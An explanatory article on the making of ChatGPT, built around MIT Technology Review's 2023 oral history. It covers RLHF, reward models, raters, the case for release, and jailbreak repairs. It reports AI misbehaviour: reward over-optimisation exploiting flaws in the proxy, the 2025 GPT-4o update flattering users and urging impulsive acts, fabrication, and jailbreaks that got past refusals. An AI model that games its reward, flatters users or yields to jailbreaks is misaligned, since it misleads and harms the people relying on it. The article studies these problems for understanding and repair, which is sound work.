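# "The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it" (MIT Technology Review, March 2023)

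## What is the article, and who speaks in it?

The magazine MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* on 3 March 2023. The article is an oral history of the origins of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Four OpenAI employees who worked on the chatbot explain how they trained and tested it, why they thought it was safe to release, and how much its popularity surprised them.

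Heaven is the magazine's senior editor for AI. Before that he was founding editor of Future Now, a BBC website about technology and geopolitics, and chief technology editor at New Scientist, and he has a PhD in computer science from Imperial College London, according to MIT Technology Review's author page, *Will Douglas Heaven*. (A similarly titled piece from January 2023, Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*, is a different article, about OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's money.)

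After a short introduction, the article consists mostly of 24 quoted passages from the employees, which Heaven describes as "edited for length and clarity" and joins with brief paragraphs of his own. His questions don't appear, and he chose the order of the answers, so a reader can't tell which employees were interviewed together, although at one point Agarwal agrees with Leike as if she had just heard him speak. Heaven's linking paragraphs contain most of the dates and technical history, as well as the article's two factual slips, both described below.

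### The four speakers

In March 2023, John Schulman was a cofounder of OpenAI and Jan Leike led its alignment team, which Heaven describes as working on how to make AI do what its users want and nothing more. Sandhini Agarwal worked on policy, and Liam Fedus was a scientist who had worked on ChatGPT.

All four are named in the acknowledgments of the post that introduced ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022). Of the 87 names listed, Schulman's is first, Fedus's eighth, Leike's 49th and Agarwal's 73rd. OpenAI did not explain the order, but the eleven names after Schulman's are alphabetical by first name, and the names after those do not continue the sequence. This suggests a core group that included Fedus, though this is a guess based only on the order of the names.

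Three of the four had also worked on ChatGPT's direct predecessor, OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Leike and his colleague Ryan Lowe wrote the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), in which they thanked Agarwal and Schulman as co-authors of the underlying research paper. So when these speakers tell Heaven that ChatGPT mostly reused an existing method, they mean one they had helped develop.

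Leike and Agarwal have eight quoted passages each, Schulman has five and Fedus has three, so two thirds of the quotations come from the people responsible for alignment and policy. This is probably why so much of the article is about refusals, misuse and known faults, and so little is about engineering.

The article doesn't quote others who could have told the story, including Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the staff of the Applied group, which turned research into products. An engineering manager who ran Applied Engineering through the launch later gave his own account of the technology in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work*. The raters, whose judgments of good and bad answers shaped the chatbot's manner, appear only in the employees' descriptions.

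### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Much of what the four say assumes some acquaintance with the technology.

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in a piece of text by training on a great deal of text. Given the words "the capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including a high one to "Paris". The program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an essay or a working piece of code. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, was a large language model trained on a large collection of text from the internet.

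But predicting text is a different task from helping a person. A model that has only learned to continue documents may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Users of GPT-3 had to coax it with carefully engineered prompts, as OpenAI put it in January 2022, and its output could still be false or offensive.

Those early users were mostly software developers, because OpenAI offered the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. A developer could write code that sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation, then build this into a product. Anyone with some programming skill could in principle have made a chatbot this way before November 2022, but Heaven notes that OpenAI had never pitched the earlier models to the general public.

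OpenAI used fine-tuning to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer takes a model that has finished its main training and trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples or feedback, which changes its behaviour while keeping its general knowledge. Fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used in the main training, so OpenAI suggested thinking of it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to produce the responses that people prefer.

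GPT-3.5 is a family of models that succeeded GPT-3. OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 model that had finished its main training in early 2022, so the underlying model was most of a year old at launch. Heaven also describes ChatGPT as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, which is accurate if one counts from GPT-3.

The article's first mistake is about InstructGPT's base model. Heaven writes that InstructGPT, released in January 2022, was an earlier fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's announcement from that month and the abstract of the research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it was fine-tuned from GPT-3. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI kept releasing instruction-following models during 2022, the later ones were based on GPT-3.5, and for a while the company didn't tell the public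 that the base had changed. Fedus, who says in the article that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model, was most likely thinking of those later versions.

The detail matters a little because the speakers maintain that ChatGPT was not much more capable than earlier models, and that the gain came from making it easier to talk to. If they are comparing it with the GPT-3.5 models that developers were already using in 2022, the base was the same and only the fine-tuning differed. If they mean the InstructGPT of January 2022, the base model had improved as well, and some of the gain may have come from that. A reader who takes Heaven's sentence at face value may therefore give the conversational training too much credit.

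### What the article covers

Heaven starts with the surprise. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a "research preview", its label for an unfinished system put out to gather feedback, and all four interviewees say they did not foresee what followed. Leike admits that the team still can't explain why it spread. They then discuss how little of the technology was new and how human feedback made the difference. For example, raters preferred answers in which the chatbot identified itself as a language model, which the team hadn't planned. Before the release, the team compared ChatGPT's risks with those of models already in use and did some red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave). They released it knowing that it made things up. A long section covers repairs. Users had found jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what it has learned to refuse. OpenAI was adding successful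 attacks to its training data in the hope that the model would learn to resist them, a technique called adversarial training. The last part covers the higher stakes now that Microsoft and Google were putting chatbots into search engines. Schulman says he underestimated how much people would care about ChatGPT's politics. The article ends with Leike saying that ChatGPT fails a lot and isn't a finished product.

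### March 2023

ChatGPT was three months old when the article came out, and OpenAI was already treating it as a business. On 23 January OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft, which had also invested in 2019 and 2021. At the start of February OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT, which had been free at launch. On 21 February the consulting firm Bain & Company (2023) announced an alliance with OpenAI, with Coca-Cola as the first client. Heaven mentions the Bain deal in connection with marketing campaigns, but Bain's plans also included call centres for banks and phone companies, and tools for financial advisers. Agarwal's remark in the article that ChatGPT "is a product now" fits these announcements better than the label "research preview" does.

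OpenAI announced GPT-4, its next major model, on 14 March, eleven days after the article appeared. None of the four mentions it in the published quotations, and only Heaven brings it up, as the model that many people assumed was behind Microsoft's new search chatbot. OpenAI would tell him only that Bing ran on one of its "next-generation models", but on the day of the announcement Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using GPT-4 all along, as GeekWire reported. So when the four spoke modestly about ChatGPT's capabilities, OpenAI already had a stronger model, and Microsoft was using it in Bing.

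It was also unusual for OpenAI employees to discuss the launch under their own names. One month earlier, Kevin Roose (2023) had given an inside account of the release in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a column for The New York Times. OpenAI declined to comment or make any employees available, so Roose relied on current and former staff who asked for anonymity because they weren't authorized to talk. Heaven got four colleagues who had worked on the chatbot to comment on the record about each stage in turn. Brockman had spoken to Forbes in February, but Heaven had much more access than other reporters had been given. Presumably OpenAI approved the interviews, which makes the article a good guide to what the company was willing to say about ChatGPT in early 2023, and Roose's anonymous sources a useful check on it.

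### The Bing date

In a second slip, Heaven writes that Microsoft revealed Bing Chat in January, but Microsoft (2023) unveiled the new Bing, with its chat feature, on 7 February, as a limited preview with a waiting list. The January date was still in a copy that a reader printed on 7 March, four days after publication.

A likely cause is confusion between the unveiling and the plan, which was reported in January. In the first week of that month, Directions on Microsoft (2023), an outlet that follows the company, relayed reports from The Information and Bloomberg that Microsoft was working to bring OpenAI's technology to Bing. According to Engadget's *Microsoft confirms Bing runs on the new GPT-4 model*, Microsoft and OpenAI also promised AI features for Bing when they renewed their partnership that month.

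The correct date changes how one passage reads, although nothing the speakers say depends on it. Bing Chat had been public for 24 days when the article appeared. Agarwal says that a single factual error had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect search engines to be right. She is reacting to events of the previous few weeks, and her comments on what search requires of a language model are early impressions.

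### Later use

People have since gone back to the article mainly for its quotations. On 30 November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called it "an interesting oral history of those first few months" and reproduced the opening remarks by Leike, Schulman and Agarwal. He presented them alongside the Forbes interview, in which Brockman recalled that nobody at OpenAI had liked the chatbot much before its release. Neuron Makers, a book published on the web, supports its claim that the company expected little from ChatGPT by quoting Fedus on not wanting to oversell it. The story also reached Portuguese-speaking readers through the magazine's Brazilian edition, according to W Radio Brasil. Scholarly citations, if there are any, are hard to find.

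## How was ChatGPT trained, and what did human raters teach it?

Heaven calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ChatGPT's "secret sauce", although OpenAI had published the method in early 2022. Leike says that a large group of people read prompts and responses and said which response they preferred, and that all of this data went into one training run. Fedus says the team used much the same method as for InstructGPT, but added some conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit".

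This is accurate but leaves out the reward model, a second program that OpenAI trained on people's choices to predict what they would choose. OpenAI then used those predictions to train the chatbot. Some of ChatGPT's odder habits probably come from differences between what people liked and what the reward model predicted they would like.

### The method

According to OpenAI's launch post, ChatGPT's trainers began by writing conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could consult a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue form, and fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model to imitate the combined set.

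The dialogues filled a gap, since only 8.4 percent of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data were chat. Fedus says the conversational data had "a big positive impact". This is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that separates the data's effect from the effects of the other changes.

Next, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It then fitted a reward model to the rankings. OpenAI gave no formulas for ChatGPT but said the methods were the same as InstructGPT's, apart from slight differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT's methods in full.

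A reward model reads a prompt and a response and produces a single number, the score. If response A scores $r_A$ and response B scores $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 that the rater prefers A, and 0.18 that the rater prefers B. The loss is then 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. Training pushes the scores about four and a half times as hard after the wrong prediction as after the right one.

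The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. OpenAI therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the human-written demonstrations. The formula has no term for whether a response is true, so truth affects the scores only as far as raters noticed and cared about it.

For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers first shuffled all the pairs together, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same prompt are very similar. They solved this by keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step.

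In the last stage the chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017, makes high-scoring responses more likely. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the quantity to maximise on average is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model in training assigns to the response, $\pi_0$ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response eight times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.08, and an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1 lowers the response's score by 0.21. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on responses much like the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable as the chatbot's responses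 grow less like those.

InstructGPT's main version had one more term, which rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from its original training data. Without it, RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The extra term recovered most of the lost performance.

OpenAI repeated the ranking and optimisation several times for ChatGPT. Leike's "one training run" may refer to the last round, with all the accumulated data.

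### The InstructGPT experiment

The best public evidence that the method works comes from InstructGPT, because OpenAI never published a comparable study of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the PPO stage, which needs no human labels. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions in OpenAI's web interface, and over 96 percent were in English. The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had contractors judge the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

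The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. To check whether the models had merely learned the tastes of the people grading them, the researchers brought in contractors who had produced no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

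The results on truthfulness are mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the input, InstructGPT invented material 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But it is safer to say the improvement on that test was small, because the results section describes it as "small but significant" and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

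InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request it was no better than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. It was also no less biased on two standard tests. The toxicity results make sense for a model that had learned to follow instructions, including harmful ones. While collecting training data, the researchers had told raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness. They put truth and harmlessness first only for the final evaluation. ChatGPT's training also taught it to refuse some requests.

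### Which InstructGPT did Fedus mean?

The models in that experiment started from GPT-3, so Fedus presumably meant a later InstructGPT when he said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT shared a language model. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its January 2022 announcement that the InstructGPT models it offered to developers were updated versions, made with the same feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method".

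Outsiders took most of the year to find out how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models on the API. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected the widespread belief that the model was a product of RLHF. OpenAI then released a description of its models, which commenters on the post summarised. It had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. This method uses human judgments but no reward model. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained using RLHF with PPO.

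| Model | Base model | Method of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT in the 2022 paper | GPT-3 | RLHF with PPO |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of demonstrations and top-rated outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF with PPO |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | RLHF with PPO, with added dialogue data |

Fedus says that the base model was the same and the fine-tuning was similar, and only text-davinci-003 fits both claims. This is a reconstruction, and he may have been speaking loosely of the whole model family. A remark by Leike when text-davinci-003 came out in late 2022 also supports this reading. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, he said that it "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable", which is nearly what he told Heaven about ChatGPT.

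### Who the raters were

The article does not give the raters' names, number or nationalities, but more is known about those who worked on InstructGPT. OpenAI recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It selected them by testing how well they spotted sensitive content, how they handled delicate prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent. Respondents generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the tasks repetitive.

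The raters agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, and to save money, only one person judged most of them. So where reasonable people would differ, the reward model usually learned one person's opinion. The researchers also influenced these opinions by writing the instructions, settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room and preferring candidates who agreed with them. They acknowledged this in the paper, and claimed only to have matched the model to a particular group of people.

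OpenAI has said much less about ChatGPT itself. Its launch post refers only to "AI trainers". According to a news article reposted on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website, OpenAI hired hundreds of people in the months before the release to use an early version, show it how to answer, rate its responses and correct its mistakes. If so, the group was several times larger than InstructGPT's, but it is unclear who they were.

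ChatGPT's human raters are easily confused with a separate group of workers who labelled toxic text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation published six weeks before Heaven's article, describes about three dozen people in Kenya who worked for the outsourcing firm Sama. From November 2021 they read passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech and labelled them by type. Their labels trained a detector of toxic text. OpenAI confirmed to TIME that it had built the detector into ChatGPT and had also used the work to clean training data. The Sama workers did not rank chatbot answers, so they had no part in teaching ChatGPT how to talk.

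The conditions were also very different from those in the InstructGPT survey. Workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Employees said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70 and that pay could reach $3.74 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had mentally scarred them. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI separately requested violent and sexual images, some of them illegal.

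### "As a language model trained by OpenAI"

Leike says this phrase "wasn't explicitly put in there", but raters ranked it highly. Agarwal agrees, and says the raters had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but also came to favour what they considered good practice, like not pretending to be something you're not.

The wording may well have emerged by itself, but the training encouraged the idea behind it. In the same answer, Leike says the training aimed, among other things, to make the chatbot clear about being an AI system and keep it from claiming abilities it lacks. Schulman later told Patel, in the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that early versions would claim to have sent an email or offer to call a taxi. The team fixed this with about 30 examples, as he remembered it, in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things, and the training generalized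 to many abilities that the examples didn't mention. The raters were therefore choosing among the outputs of a model that had already been trained to some extent to describe its limits.

Approval from raters would explain why the phrase appeared, but not why it appeared so often. OpenAI's launch post listed its overuse as a fault, along with wordiness, and gave two causes. One was bias in the training data, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The other was over-optimisation, in which a model is trained too far towards an imperfect measure of quality. If raters liked the phrase in conversations where a disclaimer was useful, the reward model may have scored any answer containing it slightly higher. PPO would then have trained ChatGPT to use the phrase even in conversations where no rater would have wanted it.

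A month before ChatGPT's release, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised language models to score highly on the proxies. At each stage, they could compare the proxy's score with the gold score it was meant to predict.

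The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in the PPO penalty and so measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. When they simply generated many responses and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

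where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty's). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak.

Gao and colleagues also showed that random error in the proxy probably doesn't explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy's score were the true score plus well-behaved noise, stronger optimisation would improve the true score by less than the proxy indicated, but would never lower it. A decline suggests that the model has found mistakes in the proxy that it can exploit repeatedly, such as a phrase that earns points in every context.

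Their result also casts doubt on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which OpenAI had added to InstructGPT to limit this problem. In their tests, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any distance from the starting model, though they warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

Because the experiment used a model in place of human judgment, it can't show how much of ChatGPT's repetitiveness came from over-optimisation. But the general pattern has held up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. Schulman co-authored the original study and could have explained this to Heaven, but the published interview doesn't mention it, and readers learn only that raters liked the phrase.

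### Follow-up questions

Leike also says that the chatbot should ask a follow-up question if the user's request isn't clear. This was the team's goal, but ChatGPT didn't do it reliably. OpenAI conceded in the launch post that its models "usually guess what the user intended", although in the post's first sample conversation, ChatGPT asks for more context when a user says some code doesn't work.

The training method may explain why ChatGPT seldom asks clarifying questions, although OpenAI did not give a reason. Trainers ranked alternative versions of a single message, so their rankings did not capture how a clarifying question could improve the next answer. Trainers would also have compared the question with full answers, and they tended to prefer whatever looked more comprehensive. OpenAI reused the older InstructGPT data, which probably didn't help, because its labellers were told to infer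 what the user meant and to skip very unclear tasks.

### When users became the raters

The raters in 2022 were paid and worked from written criteria. OpenAI later began to use the reactions of ordinary users as well, and in April 2025 this went wrong. On 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

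In that statement, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. In the longer account, published on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so the ratings probably contributed to the problem, but this is unproven.

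The sycophancy of the GPT-4o update had a similar cause to the stock phrase, but worse consequences. Georgetown Law's policy brief *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which RLHF rewards. A user who has just been told their plan is brilliant has less reason to mark down the answer than a paid rater instructed to value truth. Schulman had told Patel that RLHF felt "very safe" because a model trained this way is only trying to produce a message that pleases a human, whereas he saw more room for strange behaviour in systems that carry out long series of actions on their own. The GPT-4o update showed that pleasing people can itself cause harm.

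Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to go ahead largely because of their response. In such trials, OpenAI looks at the share of thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and the new training had just taught the model to increase that share.

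## How did OpenAI decide that ChatGPT was safe enough, and did that judgment hold?

Beta testers' approval also counted in ChatGPT's favour in 2022. Schulman tells Heaven that they had tried earlier versions for a few months and had positive impressions. But the team relied mainly on a comparison with models already available. Heaven writes that the team did nothing different to prepare for this release because it felt the bar it had set for previous models was high enough.

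### The case for release

Between them, Agarwal and Schulman argue as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 was already available, and OpenAI considered it safe enough.
2. ChatGPT produced some unwanted outputs in testing, but GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds.
3. "Limited evaluations" suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safe than other models.
4. Releasing ChatGPT as a research preview would therefore add little risk.

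This reasoning is strongest for skilled people with bad intentions. A programmer who wanted help with malware could already use GPT-3.5 through the API, so holding ChatGPT back would hardly have slowed them down. The reasoning is weaker for everyone else, because most people had never used a language model, and ChatGPT was free and needed no programming.

Most of ChatGPT's faults seem to have been ones that earlier models also had. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an early reaction from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the same view but added that ChatGPT wrote with more finesse, detail and coherence than its predecessors. People are probably more likely to believe a false statement when it is well written, so ChatGPT could do more harm than earlier models even if it made errors at the same rate.

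The number of users matters too. Suppose a share $p$ of conversations goes badly and people hold $N$ conversations. The expected number of bad ones is $pN$, so a safer model lowers the total only if

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} < \frac{N_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{new}}}$$

If use grows tenfold, the rate of harmful responses has to fall by more than 90 percent for their total number to fall. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (December 2024) reports that most OpenAI employees guessed in an internal poll that ChatGPT would get 10,000 to 50,000 users. It passed a million, twenty times the highest of those guesses, within five days and 30 million within two months. Schulman claims only that ChatGPT seemed "a bit" better, and a small improvement would not offset that much extra use.

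The benefits also grew with the number of users, so the rate of harm per conversation seems the fairer measure for something like a bad recipe. But it doesn't work for spam and scams, which The Verge counts among ChatGPT's most distinctive uses, because the victims never chose to use ChatGPT.

Agarwal also says that a language model needs to behave very differently in a search engine than in a playful chatbot. This counts against her own argument, though she doesn't present it that way. If she's right, GPT-3.5's record among developers was weak evidence of what would happen when the general public started asking ChatGPT for facts. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, made a similar point to The Verge two years later. He said that early adopters had been comfortable double-checking its answers, but that most people aren't engineers and should be able to rely on it like any other tool, which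 they couldn't yet do. By then, made-up information from ChatGPT had appeared in court filings.

Agarwal's conclusion was reasonable for the small experiment the team expected, but it did not hold for the actual release. Calling ChatGPT a research preview did not limit who used it or what they used it for.

The evaluations are hard to judge because neither Schulman nor the launch post gives figures. In the post, OpenAI credits human feedback with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", which sounds like more than Schulman's "a bit". OpenAI may be comparing ChatGPT to GPT-3 there, while Schulman may be comparing it to InstructGPT. OpenAI published one direct comparison with InstructGPT, in which a user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answers that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT points out that he died in 1506, then offers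 to imagine the visit anyway. The example shows the kind of improvement OpenAI had in mind, but OpenAI chose it, and one example can't show how often ChatGPT did better.

### What OpenAI checked before the launch

Leike describes some additional red-teaming, in which "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model" and outside groups did the same. Trusted users also had early access and gave feedback. The Verge reports that one early test group had about 50 friends and family members. Turley emailed each of them every day, and Fedus recalled that about a tenth used the chatbot daily. Such a group can show whether people enjoy a product, but it is too small and friendly to reveal much about misuse.

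The testing looks more hurried in two later accounts than in Leike's. OpenAI researcher Christina Kim told The Verge that two weeks before the launch, much of the system existed but the team had not tested it for security vulnerabilities, so they spent the remaining time red-teaming heavily. In November 2023, The Atlantic reported that many employees not directly involved, including some in safety functions, didn't realise ChatGPT had launched (quoted in Willison, 2023).

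Neither account contradicts Leike outright. Kim confirms that the red-teaming happened, and "additional" testing could easily fit into two weeks. Safety staff could also have attacked the model and then missed a quiet release. But if The Atlantic is right, "everybody" was probably an exaggeration, and approving the launch didn't formally involve all the safety staff, or they would all have known about it. Leike doesn't say how many people took part, how long they spent or what they tried, so readers can't tell how thorough the testing was.

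ChatGPT also had two safeguards of its own, one of which was refusing requests. Agarwal says that the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from training on human preferences. Leike lists writing a refusal message among the things the training was meant to teach, so Agarwal presumably means that nobody wrote a rule for each forbidden request. A model that learns from examples can refuse requests nobody thought of, but nobody can say exactly which requests it will refuse, and Agarwal concedes that users could easily write prompts that got past this safeguard.

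The other safeguard was a content filter, which none of the four mentions in the article. OpenAI's launch post says that its Moderation API, a separate program that classifies text, would warn about or block certain types of unsafe content. Because the filter is separate, it can still catch unsafe text when a user gets the chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. OpenAI expected the filter to miss some unsafe text and flag some harmless text, and asked users to report both.

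### Why ChatGPT made things up

Schulman says the team's biggest concern was factuality, because the model "likes to fabricate things". In the launch post, OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix.

Reinforcement learning had no source of truth, since the reward model predicted only what raters would prefer.

Making the model more cautious also had a cost, because it then declined questions that it could have answered correctly.

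The third reason is that the ideal answer for a model to imitate depends on what the model has learned, but a trainer can write only what the trainer knows. Suppose the trainer knows when a small-town bridge opened and gives the year. If the model never learned that date, imitating the answer teaches it to supply a year whether or not it has learned one. If the trainer writes "I'm not sure" about something the model did learn, imitating that answer teaches it to withhold a fact.

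All three reasons concern fine-tuning. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also covers the stages before and after fine-tuning. The accompanying research paper of the same title argues that some errors arise in the main training, when the model learns to predict text. It treats them as failures of classification. If a model can't tell true statements from false ones on some subject, it will produce some false ones when writing about it. Grammar follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only produce a plausible one.

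The paper's other argument is that these errors persist because most tests of language models reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If the test deducted half a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.35 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one third. Developers who choose models by their scores on the usual kind of test will therefore favour models that guess confidently.

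OpenAI has not said how it scored Schulman's "limited evaluations". If it counted only correct answers, a model that guessed more often could have looked more factual while misleading users more.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5, its main model when the paper came out, hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still did so. The company said hallucination "remains stubbornly hard to fully solve". Schulman was right to be concerned about this fault, which he was willing to accept in the 2022 release and which turned out to be one of the most persistent.

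### Releasing in order to learn

The speakers answer most of these objections by saying that nobody can find all of a system's faults before people use it. OpenAI has a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems in steps and corrects them based on what it learns from their use. Fedus says that deploying, getting feedback and refining can produce the most capable and best-aligned technology. Leike says it is very hard to foresee what will happen "when a system hits the real world", but that this is no excuse for ignoring problems one does anticipate.

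That is a good argument for releasing a system that may have unknown faults, but OpenAI already knew about most of the faults discussed in the article. Schulman knew that the model fabricated things, Leike says the team knew jailbreaking was possible, and Agarwal describes bias as one of the issues "that we knew existed". To justify release despite those faults, OpenAI had to rely on the comparison with GPT-3.5, or on the faults being tolerable while it repaired them.

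OpenAI also expanded access in one very large step, from small test groups to anyone with an internet connection. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot ten weeks later with a waiting list, which let it control how fast the audience grew. A waiting list would have given OpenAI less varied feedback but more time to respond to it. By late 2024 Turley seemed to have come to prefer smaller steps, at least for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, telling The Verge, "The last thing I want is a big bang release."

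### The repairs

In the weeks after the launch, Agarwal says, the team reviewed the worst outputs people had found and discussed how to fix each one. Heaven mentions code for stealing credit card numbers and songs about God's love for rapist priests. Some had gone viral on Twitter, and people reported others privately. OpenAI also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits, an idea it took partly from the bounties software companies pay for finding security flaws.

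In its launch post, OpenAI asked especially for examples of harmful outputs from ordinary use, but Agarwal says many of the examples the team reviewed were jailbreaks. This is probably because shocking screenshots spread much faster than wrong answers that nobody checks. If a team starts with the worst public examples, it will tend to fix dramatic faults before common ones.

OpenAI had a more systematic approach by 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company said in November that it monitored most internal and external use of its models, and that it reviewed alerts from employees' use of a model before releasing it to the public.

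OpenAI's main fix for jailbreaks was adversarial training, in which a second chatbot generated attacks on ChatGPT, according to Heaven. The second chatbot can try far more prompts than a human team, but ChatGPT learns only from the attacks that chatbot finds. Agarwal says OpenAI also added jailbreaks to its testing data. These tests catch old faults if they return, but a model that passes a test on attacks it has trained on may still fail against new ones.

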